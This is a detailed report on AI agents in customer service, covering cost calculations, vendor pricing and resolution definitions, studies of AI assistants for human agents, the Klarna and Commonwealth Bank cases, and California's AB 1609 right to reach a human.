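When errors cost little, the AI agent saves money as long as it resolves more than 40% of contacts. At a resolution rate of 65%, it saves money as long as an error costs less than $127.50. A shop that occasionally sends a customer a second pair of socks loses much less than that per error. Letting a thief into an account costs a bank far more, so the bank would need an error rate much lower than 2% to save money.

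As the AI agent resolves more contacts, the cases left for people get harder. If those cases cost $12 each instead of $7, the saving in the basic example disappears. The figure for a also has to include set-up and upkeep. Salesforce, for example, had to correct outdated help articles and delete many because contradictory ones confused the system. If such work costs $100,000 a year, it adds two cents per contact for a firm with five million contacts and $2 for a firm with 50,000. The smaller firm would then pay $6.25 per contact, more than it paid for people.

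The formula can also overstate the AI agent's savings if r includes people who would never have contacted a human agent. At Salesforce, the AI agent resolved roughly 11 conversations for each support case that disappeared. At that ratio, a client paying $2 per resolution would spend about $22 to avoid one human contact. Its customers would get ten extra answers, which have some value, but the client would save money only if a human contact cost more than $22. Technical support cases often cost more than that, but questions about a parcel do not.

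### What vendors charge

Vendors' prices suggest that a = $1 is realistic. Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* recounts that Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, then added per-action pricing in 2025 and per-resolution pricing in July 2026. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per resolution for its ready-made Help Agent and about $0.10 per action for other uses, so an order-status question that takes two actions costs about $0.20. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* compares Fin's price of $0.99 with Zendesk's $1.50 for clients that commit to a volume and Gorgias's $0.60 to $1.27.

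If a firm pays only for resolutions, its cost per contact is the price per resolution multiplied by r. The table applies these prices to the example above.

| Price | AI cost per contact (a) | Total cost per contact |
|---|---|---|
| Gorgias, $0.60 to $1.27 per resolution | $0.39 to $0.83 | $3.64 to $4.08 |
| Fin, $0.99 per resolution | $0.64 | $3.89 |
| Zendesk, $1.50 per resolution | $0.98 | $4.23 |
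| Salesforce, $2 per resolution | $1.30 | $4.55 |
| Salesforce, $2 per conversation | $2.00 | $5.25 |

All of these are below $6, before set-up costs, but not necessarily below the cost of an offshore contact centre. Gartner (2026) predicts that a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost firms that serve consumers. If an all-human service costs $3 per contact and the harder cases cost $3.50, the formula gives $1 + $1.23 + $0.80 = $3.03, so there is no saving even at today's prices. This may be one reason outsourcing to the Philippines is still growing.

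Gartner expects costs to rise because data centres are getting more expensive, vendors will stop selling below cost, and harder cases need more computing. Its analyst Patrick Quinlan thinks full automation will be too expensive for most organisations. According to PPC Land, Altman told the Federal Reserve conference that the cost of AI processing had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years and would keep falling at that rate for five more. Both could be right, since a unit of computing can get cheaper while each case uses more of it. Even if the AI agent were free, the cost in the basic example would fall only from $4.25 to $3.25. Raising the resolution rate from 65% to 80% would save slightly more.

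### Costs that fall on customers

Critics object that customers' lost time, which the cost formula does not count, offsets some of the saving. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the bill on access to human service, argues that chatbots save companies money while customers waste time on problems that a person could fix in five minutes.

The value of customers' time can be added to the calculation. Suppose customers value their time at $20 an hour and used to wait six minutes for a human agent, at a cost of $2. If the AI agent answers 65% of them at once, they save an average of $1.30 per contact. The other 35% spend time with the AI agent before they reach a person. If they lose six minutes each, the average loss is $0.70 per contact, and customers as a group still gain. If they lose 20 minutes, the average loss is $2.33, which leaves customers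 $1.03 worse off per contact, more than half of what the firm saves. The losses also fall on different customers from the gains, because the AI agent is more likely to fail on unusual problems.

Supporters reply that human service was never as good as its defenders remember. Altman compares AI agents with phone menus and transfers, which many customers would happily give up. Supporters also say that the new pricing protects customers. According to Salesforce, the client pays nothing for Help Agent when a customer asks for a person or leaves unhappy, so the vendor has a reason to solve the problem. Salesforce also responded to its frustrated customers by letting more of them through to a person.

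That last step is the most convincing part of the reply, because it shows that a firm can automate heavily and still let customers reach a person. The pricing argument is weaker. Martin obtained Salesforce's exact definition of a resolution for *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The conversation must have at least two turns, the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the customer must either have stayed with the AI or have given explicitly positive feedback. A chat therefore counts as resolved, and the client pays $2, even if the customer says nothing for two hours or closes the tab and goes to a competitor. If the same customer had asked for a person and left no feedback, Salesforce would have earned nothing and the client would have paid for a human agent. Both companies therefore do better financially when a customer gives up quietly than when the customer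 insists on a person, at least until that customer stops buying.

### How far to trust the vendors' figures

The other serious objection is that almost every number in favour of this view comes from a company with something to sell. Salesforce's resolution rates are hard to reconcile. It has published 84% after one million conversations, 63% after 2.6 million, 70% after 4.3 million and "more than 63%" after five million. If the last two rates were exact and used the same definition, the AI agent would have resolved only about 20% of the latest 700,000 conversations. More likely, the definitions differ or Salesforce updated the total but left an old percentage on the page. The difference matters to a buyer because, in the basic example, each contact costs $4.39 at a 63% resolution rate and $2.92 at 84%.

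Fin has the same difficulty. Its average is 76%, and Fin says in its comparison of pricing models that it counts only cases where the customer's problem was "confirmed solved". But it also bills for assumed resolutions, and Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that these include frustrated customers who leave. Fin also charges $0.99 when it completes a procedure that the client has set up to end with a human agent, so the client pays for both Fin and the agent.

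Mitchell reports that a former Salesforce employee called Benioff's account of the job cuts a lie and said the product was not ready. Others predicted that Salesforce would follow Klarna, the payments company that promoted its savings from AI customer service and later brought back human staff. Benioff told analysts that people struggled to understand what was possible, and that some executives in the industry were talking "absolute nonsense".

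Some vendors provide evidence of how well their AI agents perform. Salesforce publishes performance figures for its own help site and offers clients the full transcripts if they dispute a bill. Zendesk waits 72 hours to see whether the customer comes back, then has a language model assess from the conversation whether the problem was solved. If the model finds that it wasn't, Zendesk counts the case only as contained, meaning that no human agent handled it. This check identifies some of the customers who gave up, but a transcript doesn't show whether a refund arrived.

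Instead of relying on these definitions, a buyer can send a random half of its contacts to the AI agent and the rest to people, then count how many customers in each group come back within a month, complain or close their accounts. A firm with 50,000 contacts a year could get a useful answer in a few weeks, and it would learn its own values of r, p and L instead of the vendor's.

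## The case for using AI to assist human agents

Researchers have run trials of roughly this kind on a more modest use of AI, in which software suggests a reply and a person decides what to send. These trials are the main evidence for a mixed approach, in which AI agents handle routine contacts and human agents handle the rest with advice from AI. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (Pachtrachai, Pornpichitsuwan et al., 2026) describes a call-centre system that could handle the routine contacts. It answers common requests for information and transfers cases to staff when it can't resolve them.

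Supporters expect fewer serious mistakes, because an employee can catch a bad AI suggestion before the customer reads it. They also want a person available to customers whose real problem isn't the one they first describe. This approach differs from heavy automation partly in degree, since even Salesforce still employs thousands of human agents. The two sides disagree mostly about who should handle doubtful cases, and whether a firm should use the time it saves to improve service or to reduce its payroll.

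### The first large study

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 human agents at a large American software company and its contractors. Most worked in the Philippines and gave technical support by chat to small businesses in the United States. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong.

The tool's maker built it on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which it trained further on the company's past chats. The training data recorded whether each chat had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the human agent was one of the company's best. The tool could therefore learn habits that nobody had written down, such as asking more questions before diagnosing the problem. It showed suggested replies and links to technical documents only to the human agent, who could edit or ignore them.

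The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Everyone had to attend a three-hour training session first, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once because customers would have had to wait. In October 2020 about 5% of an average team had access, and by January about 70%. Because colleagues got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare them with this equation:

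yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of issues that person i resolved per hour in month t. The term δ removes changes that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α removes lasting differences between people. X accounts for time in the job, and ε is the unexplained remainder. AI is 1 once the person has the tool and 0 before, so β measures the tool's effect, provided that productivity would otherwise have changed equally for people with and without it. Without α and X, the estimated gain is 24%. Including them lowers it to 15%, partly because the people who got the tool were already more productive. A small randomised pilot, in which 22 people got the tool, produced similar results.

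| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, which could be chance |
| Customers who would recommend the human agent, minus those who would not | 80% | −0.1 points, effectively none |

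Nearly all the gain came from speed. Chats ended sooner, and people handled more of them at once.

With the tool, the least skilled fifth of human agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate others took eight to ten months to reach. Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the most skilled agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate answer when they could have written a better one.

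Part of the improvement seems to have come from workers learning. When the software crashed, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so this estimate is rough. The tool also shortened chats on moderately rare topics by about 14%, compared with 10% on the most common ones. This favours the mixed approach, since an AI agent is most likely to leave unusual problems to people.

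Customers became more polite too. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average tone of their messages rose by 0.18 from a baseline of 0.14. The share of chats in which a customer asked for a manager fell from about 6% to 4.5%. Departures among human agents with less than six months in the job fell by about 40%, though the company may have given the tool to agents it expected to stay.

The events studied took place about two years before ChatGPT appeared, with a model far weaker than those of 2026. A better model should give better advice, but it can also handle more cases without a person, so the study provides little evidence of how many human agents a firm needs now.

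### What later studies found

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a newer tool at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The experiment covered 5,940 human agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of them. It proposed a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

The gains were much smaller than 15%. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about six seconds, and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Human agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. For human agents who took up the tool, using it in every chat instead of none would shorten chats by about 4% and raise ratings by 0.18 points. Taobao's chats are short and follow standard procedures, and human agents often have to wait for a seller to approve a solution, so there was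 less time to save.

The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what human agents could offer also stayed the same. The assistant made conversations quicker and more pleasant, but it didn't give agents more power to fix the problem. A better language model wouldn't remove this serious limit on what assistance can do for customers.

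Access to the tool lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the fifth of human agents with the highest previous ratings, and slightly increased their repeat contacts. The top agents who used it spent more time in other customers' chats and took longer to reply, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that worked well. The lowest-rated fifth gained 0.81 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the average gain of 0.04, because five equal groups with the reported effects would average about 0.16. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size. Even so, two studies in very different workplaces found that assistance helps weaker staff most and can make the strongest slightly worse.

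Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 human agents. Those who received suggested replies answered 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy. The gain was again largest for new staff. But customers complaining about the same fault for a second time felt hardly any better, since no wording could fix a recurring delivery problem. When a chatbot had just failed to help, a very quick reply from a person made customers suspect they were still talking to a bot, and a short delay improved their mood.

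In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI improved the mood of agents at a meal-delivery company who worked only by chat. It worsened the mood of those who also covered other channels, apparently because the work they did without the tool now felt harder by comparison.

### Comparing the costs

These studies compare people who have the tool with people who don't, so they don't show whether an assisted person does better than an AI agent alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of more than 100 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Those experiments covered many tasks besides customer service, but they are still a reason not to assume that a person always improves the result.

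The example from the previous section, in which an AI agent cut the cost per contact from $6 to $4.25, gives an idea of the money involved. If assistance lets people handle 15% more cases per hour, the cost of each case they handle falls by the same factor:

Cost per contact = a + (1 − r)(h ÷ 1.15) + pL

Here h is the cost of a human agent on each remaining case, and the other terms are unchanged. The last row of the table assumes that the firm uses the AI agent only for the safest half of contacts, which cuts harmful errors from 2% to 0.5%.

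| Approach | Cost per contact |
|---|---|
| People without AI | $6.00 |
| People with an AI assistant | $5.22 |
| AI agent resolves 65%, people work without an assistant | $4.25 |
| AI agent resolves 65%, people have an assistant | $3.93 |
| AI agent resolves the safest 50%, people have an assistant | $4.24 |

These figures leave out the price of the assistant. Assistance alone saves far less than an AI agent, which is why few firms stop there. But the cautious mix in the last row, which automates less and gives human agents an assistant, costs almost the same as the more automated service without one. A firm can therefore leave considerably more cases to people without paying more, as long as this prevents expensive mistakes.

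### Klarna

People cite Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay in instalments, more often than any other company in this argument. In early 2024 it launched an AI agent built on OpenAI's technology. In a press release reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said the agent held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

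Klarna also said in the release that the AI agent was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. This was an estimate of workload, though many readers took it as a count of dismissals. The estimate is puzzling because 2.3 million conversations at 11 minutes each come to about 420,000 hours, enough to occupy some 2,600 people who each handle one chat at a time. Either Klarna assumed that people handle several chats at once, or the 11 minutes included waiting, or many of the conversations would never have reached a person.

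Klarna also stopped hiring. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised that part of the savings would go towards the remaining employees' pay, according to Fortune (2024). He had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results, to argue that AI could eventually do every job.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting freelance human agents who could work from home and choose their own hours, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber's. He also said that customers should always be able to reach a person.

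Siemiatkowski disputed headlines that Klarna's experiment with AI had failed, and said the company was giving AI more customer service work. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying that the AI agent was still handling about 1.3 million errands, or customer requests. That figure can't be compared directly with the 2.3 million conversations of the first month, because one errand may take several conversations. Customer Experience Dive reported that by November 2025 Klarna put the AI agent's work at the equivalent of 853 full-time employees, up from 700.

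Fortune (2026) gave the figure as 800 in February, and reported that Klarna had more than halved its workforce since 2022, from over 7,000. Siemiatkowski said the company was relying on about 20% of employees leaving each year. At that rate, a firm of 7,000 that hires nobody has fewer than 3,600 people after three years. Klarna's workforce total covers every department, though, so it doesn't measure the loss of customer service jobs. Also in February, Siemiatkowski again admitted on a podcast that Klarna had focused too much on cost. By then the company was recruiting some of its own customers as service staff, according to CX Foundation (2026), and had deleted the 2024 press release.

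Klarna kept its AI agent, gave it more work and added human agents for customers who needed or wanted one. People often claim, wrongly, that it abandoned AI customer service.

It is less clear how much quality suffered. The analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI agent couldn't deal with complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after the launch. Both can be true, because most contacts are simple. If nine customers in ten have simple questions and rate the service 4.1 instead of 4.0, while the tenth has a complicated question and rates it 3.1, the average stays at 4.0.

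### Why firms cut jobs too early

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had based on a forecast its own staff could see was wrong. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, including these 45, and that its voice bot was reducing the number of calls that reached people. Union members said that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

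The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had wrongly concluded that it no longer needed the 45 jobs. It let the affected workers choose between staying and taking a voluntary payout, and it kept the bot. The case shows how easily a bank can misjudge a voice bot's effect in the first few weeks, and why it helps to have someone who can challenge the figures. It doesn't show that voice bots fail. Workers at an outsourcing company rarely get a hearing when they lose a contract for the same reason.

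Firms have several reasons to replace staff with AI before they have evidence that it works. Wage savings appear in the next accounts, while dissatisfied customers may take years to leave. Klarna was also preparing for its September 2025 public share offering, and a story about AI replacing labour appeals to investors. A high containment rate can also make a system look more successful than it is.

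High turnover adds to the pressure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000. A manager who expects an AI agent to take half the calls by next summer will hesitate to spend that much on a recruit now. If the forecast is wrong, the firm will be short of trained people even though it has dismissed nobody. Hiring 100 replacements may then cost $1 million to $2 million, and they will take months to work at full speed.

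### What leaves with experienced staff

Leggett mainly criticized Klarna for letting go of people with institutional knowledge. In customer service, this includes knowing which error message is misleading, which warehouse loses parcels and which colleague can correct a bill that can't be changed in the system. Little of this knowledge is in the help pages an AI agent reads, because nobody thought to write it down or it changes every month.

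Past conversations preserve some of this knowledge, but they go out of date when the product changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that a tool trained on old chats could promote outdated practices. Experienced staff are the first to notice a new fault and find a way round it, and the software can learn their solution only after someone has used it. A manager they interviewed said that the most skilled staff at some contact centres already review AI suggestions and write better ones. A firm that lets these people leave may see no decline in service quality for a while, because the AI agent still has their old answers.

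Under the mixed approach, recruits lose practice because an AI agent takes the routine questions they used to learn on. The study at the software company suggests that an AI assistant can make up for some of this. But the recruits in that study still had plenty of routine chats to learn from, and nobody has shown that beginners can become experts if they start with only hard cases.

### Whether assistance leads to replacement

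Critics say assistance is only a step towards replacement, because human agents teach the system that will later do their jobs. The evidence for this is strong. The software company's assistant learned from its best employees' chats. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes how to build an AI agent that imitates a call-centre worker, using recordings of that worker's calls.

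Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, explain how a firm can capture a human agent's expertise during ordinary work. In their example, an AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer, and a human agent replaces it with one offering a hardship exception that the firm has approved. The system stores both versions. A quality team approves the correction as an example answer that the assistant can look up in similar cases. Later, the firm uses both replies to train a model to prefer the agent's version, and builds that model into the next assistant. The firm keeps the benefit of the agent's judgement even if the agent resigns.

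Supporters can answer that refusing an assistant wouldn't protect anyone, since most contact centres already record their conversations. Models have also improved enough that a firm can set up an AI agent with little more than its help pages and written policies. Firms therefore have less need of staff conversations to replace their staff, but replacement also becomes easier. The critics are probably right about routine work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves calculate that the company they studied could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours, and they accept that firms may develop systems that need no human agents.

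The argument is weaker for cases that depend on new facts or on a decision the firm doesn't want to leave to software. A recording of an agent granting a hardship exception shows what the agent said, but often not what they checked first or why they refused the next caller. Firms will keep people for such cases as long as mistakes are expensive enough, although they could need far fewer than they employ today.

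A separate question is what human agents should receive for helping to train these systems. Agents who expect the firm to use their knowledge against them have a reason to withhold it, which would make the assistant worse for everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest rewarding people who contribute to training. Ekelhart and colleagues propose that firms record who contributed what at the moment of writing, and agree in advance what workers may take with them when they leave. Early recording matters because a firm can find and remove a correction while it is in a log or a library of example answers, but once the correction has been used to train a model, there is no reliable way to identify what one person added or to remove it.

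## The case for a legal right to reach a person

Whether a firm automates nearly everything or gives its staff AI assistants, it decides which customers may speak to a human agent. Salesforce let more customers through after reading their complaints, and Klarna's chief executive said a person should always be available, but either company could change its policy. Unions, consumer groups and some legislators want the law to decide this instead. California passed such a law in September 2026, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, usually known by its bill number, AB 1609.

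### Why supporters don't leave it to the market

A firm with poor service loses customers to a firm with better service only if customers can compare the two before they buy. They can compare prices, but they can't easily find out how an internet provider treats someone whose bill is wrong.

Suppose a provider has a million customers, and each year 3% have a problem that only a person can solve. Handling each of these 30,000 cases costs $20, or 60 cents per customer. Without a person, each affected customer loses $100, or an average of $3 per customer. On average, customers would be better off paying the extra 60 cents. But if they can't tell which provider will help them, many will choose the one that charges 60 cents less. Reviews solve part of this problem, and a firm can advertise that people answer its phones. Both work better for a shop that customers use every month than for an insurer,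 since most people rarely make a claim.

Customers who discover the problem later may be unable to leave because they have a fixed contract, a debt or an open claim with the firm. *Public consultation*, a submission on EU consumer policy from Finland's consumer authority (KKV), points out that people often face standard contracts that they can only accept or reject. ECC-Net, a network of European advice centres, describes customers who struggle to end unwanted subscriptions, sometimes because they can't contact the seller. In those cases, bad service earns the firm money because the customer keeps paying.

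Supporters also argue that people need help most when their case is unusual. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, accepts that automation works well for routine requests. His office said when announcing the Assembly vote that automation often handles cases poorly when they need judgement, flexibility or empathy, and that delays can affect access to medicines, travel and utilities (Office of Assemblymember Zbur, 2026). A good average satisfaction score can hide failures in unusual cases.

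The unions also have a second motive, which is to protect jobs. The Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff, sponsored AB 1609. In a letter to legislators, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the union warned that AI may displace workers as well as frustrate customers. Nearly all the bill's registered supporters were unions. The others included a technology campaign group and an association of retired state employees, but none of the large national consumer organisations. Consumer groups are more prominent in the European debate. *POSITION PAPER DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer association DECO, calls for a right to human review of contracts that consumers conclude with AI systems.

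Legislators relied heavily on surveys. In an Ipsos paper cited by the Assembly committee, 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of those willing to wait, or about 13% of all respondents, would wait 11 minutes or more. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and respondents may have been describing older, scripted chatbots. The surveys are better evidence that customers want the option of reaching a person than that they would use it often.

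### What AB 1609 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It passed its final Assembly vote by 58 to 18.

The law covers private businesses that have more than $500 million in yearly US revenue and provide goods or services to customers in California. A customer is a person whose account address is in the state. The right to reach a person also applies to ordinary telephone menus, so a firm can fall under the law without using AI.

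The law defines a service as something the customer pays for, so it doesn't cover free services. It is less clear about services with both free and paid versions. It excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option", which could mean either the free version alone or the whole service. A music company with millions of paying subscribers might therefore argue that it is exempt.

The disclosure rules forbid firms from presenting a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the firm must state clearly that the chatbot is artificial, in the same medium as the conversation, so a voice system would have to say it aloud. California already had a 2018 law on undisclosed bots, but it applied only to people who intended to deceive others to make a sale or influence a vote. The new rules don't depend on intent, so they also cover an AI agent that answers questions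 about a customer's bill.

During regular business hours, the firm must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent on every customer service channel. An ordinary command, a menu choice or a spoken request is enough. Business hours include either ten hours a day for five days a week or eight hours a day for seven, so the right applies for roughly a third of the week, and a customer who writes at midnight may find only the AI agent.

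Once a customer asks for a person, the firm must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a human agent within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. The firm chooses which. Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

After a customer has reached someone, the law also requires the firm to try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total under an hour, including time in queues for escalation. Firms that sell online and have a customer service telephone line must publish the number on their website. A firm without a telephone line doesn't have to open one if customers can promptly reach a person in another way.

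A firm meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply with the law. Missing the 15-minute limit on a busy afternoon is therefore not automatically a violation. The law also excuses firms that can't comply because of emergencies, power cuts, computer outages or other events beyond their control.

AB 1609 exempts several organisations, including consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit records, and hospitals, for communications about care, appointments, billing and insurance. It also exempts lines that serve only other businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's service rules for their industries. These exemptions leave out some of the cases that supporters used in their argument. For example, a patient who disputes a hospital bill has no right under AB 1609 to speak to a person, although a customer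 who disputes a price at a large enough shop does.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so a customer who never reaches a person can complain to them but can't sue under the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether every failed call is a separate violation. If it is, 1,000 failed calls could cost a firm almost $10 million. If a court treats a bad system as one violation, the maximum is $5,000, which is 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest firm the law covers.

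### How the bill softened

When Assemblymember Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026, his office promised that customers would reach a live representative within five minutes. The first full draft, from March, kept that limit. The table compares that draft with the law.

| Provision | March 2026 draft | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
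| Strength of the duty | Firm must succeed | Firm must make a good-faith effort |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | Firm's regular business hours |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Telephone line | Compulsory for online firms | Firms without one need not open one |
| Complaints process | Compulsory | None |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 |

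Most of the changes came in stages. In April Zbur raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the good-faith standard. In June he reduced the first penalty and let firms offer appointments, at first within an hour and later within a business day. The hospital exemption first covered only nonprofit hospitals and later covered all of them.

The bill became stricter in two ways. The March draft required prosecutors to show a "pattern or practice" of violations before seeking a penalty, and the final law dropped that condition. The draft also covered only firms that used a customer service chatbot. Under the final wording, a firm can't escape the law by removing its chatbot.

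The longer holds can discourage small claims. For a customer who values their time at $20 an hour, the March draft would have limited the cost of waiting on hold to about $3.30, but under the law it can reach $20. Once the time spent talking is added, the customer has little reason to pursue a $30 refund.

### The industry's case against it

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed every version. Its members included banks, insurers, travel companies, debt collectors and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms. In April, CalChamber (2026) called the March draft infeasible and warned of massive costs. It remained opposed in May, after the good-faith standard was added, and made its fullest case in a June letter.

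The coalition's main practical objection concerns peaks in demand, such as when a storm cancels flights or a website fails. It argued that a strict time limit would force a firm to employ enough people for its busiest hour all year round. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank on the March draft, adds that these fluctuations are one of the main reasons firms use chatbots.

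A simple example shows how much this depends on the details. Suppose 60 customers an hour normally ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, so ten human agents can just keep up. One day, demand rises to 180 customers an hour for two hours, then returns to normal. The table shows how many human agents the firm needs to keep every customer's wait within the limit, if nobody gives up and the calls arrive evenly.

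| Limit on the wait | Human agents needed |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 27 |
| Appointment within one business day | 11 |

Raising the limit from five minutes to 15 saves almost nothing, because in a two-hour peak the queue soon exceeds either limit. Appointments remove nearly all the extra cost. With 11 people, the last customer of the peak waits about three and a half hours, which is within one business day. However, the firm needs almost four ten-hour days to clear the backlog, and customers still have to wait during much of that time. The final law therefore addresses the objection about peaks by letting firms make customers wait. The good-faith standard may relieve firms further, since a firm that staffs sensibly for normal demand can argue that it has complied even if it misses the limit during a rare peak.

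The coalition also argued that time limits make service worse. Human agents working under a time limit may hurry, make mistakes or skip a security check. A utility needs to answer a caller who smells gas before one who has a question about a bill, and a uniform limit makes that harder. The reply is that AB 1609 limits waiting, not the length of a conversation, and that a firm can take the gas call at once and give the caller with the billing question an appointment. But a manager with too few staff can meet a waiting limit only by shortening or postponing calls, so human agents would still be under pressure.

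Internet Works, an association of online companies, objected that the bill treated free apps, paid subscriptions and marketplaces alike. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it said that a firm that offered an AI chatbot to a few users could have to provide human support for all its users, and that firms would therefore avoid useful AI and rely on help pages and forums instead. The law addresses most of these objections because it excludes free services and applies with or without a chatbot, so giving up AI would not reduce a firm's obligations.

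Industry groups also denied that the telephone is the best way to help people. A customer may have to send documents to prove who they are, which is easier online, and recorded calls can contain sensitive information. Legislators largely accepted this point when they removed the duty to open a telephone line.

The remaining objection is cost, which the coalition expects firms to pass on to customers. In the earlier example, an AI agent cut the cost per contact from $6 to $4.25. If the right to a person led another 10% of customers to switch from the AI agent to a human agent, the cost would rise by 70 cents to $4.95. The firm would still save $1.05 per contact. The increase would be larger for a firm that has made people very hard to reach, because more of its customers want to reach a person but can't.

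The coalition wanted the law to let an AI agent try to solve the problem before a customer could demand a person, but legislators didn't add this condition. The law doesn't stop the AI agent from continuing to help during the 15-minute wait, though, and some customers will no longer need a person by the time one is free.

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human agent finishes. The technical part of compliance should therefore be cheap for most firms, though they still have to pay people to take the transferred conversations.

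### Whether prosecutors can enforce it

Reason Foundation also argued that the March draft would be hard to enforce. The draft didn't require firms to record or report how long customers waited, so the attorney general would have had to rely on complaints. Zbur's January outline had called for tracking systems, but the draft left them out.

This criticism also applies to the final law. Prosecutors no longer have to prove a pattern of violations, but the law has no reporting duty and no longer requires firms to run a complaints process. Contact-centre software records when each customer asked for a person and when someone answered. Prosecutors can demand such records once they open an investigation, but it is harder for them to know which firms to investigate. The state's analysts expect the Department of Justice to need at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if it enforces the law,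 which would pay for only a small team.

Reason Foundation proposed a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, regardless of who or what solves them. This is attractive because a customer who gets a refund from an AI agent in two minutes does not need a person. But the state would first have to define a solved problem. Vendors already disagree on the definition, and some count a problem as solved when the customer simply leaves. A firm could also claim that it had resolved a request by refusing it. Waiting time is a cruder measure of service, but it is much easier to check.

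The law does little for the unions' other aim, protecting jobs. It sets no minimum number of staff, and the person who answers can be a contractor in Manila. But it makes it difficult for a large firm to close its human service altogether.

### Laws and proposals elsewhere

European law has long required traders to give customers contact details such as a postal address and telephone number. The legal blog Inside Privacy explains that a chatbot therefore can't be a firm's only contact channel. But the European Commission's review of consumer law found that EU consumers had no general right to demand a person when dealing with a chatbot.

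EU Directive 2023/2673 gives customers a right to reach a person when they buy loans, insurance and other financial products at a distance. Its rules have applied since June 2026. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, Wilson reported in July that Ireland's Department of Finance was putting EU rules on human assistance into effect, and described them as a right for shoppers. The directive's right to reach a person covers only financial services, so it doesn't help a shopper whose order is late.

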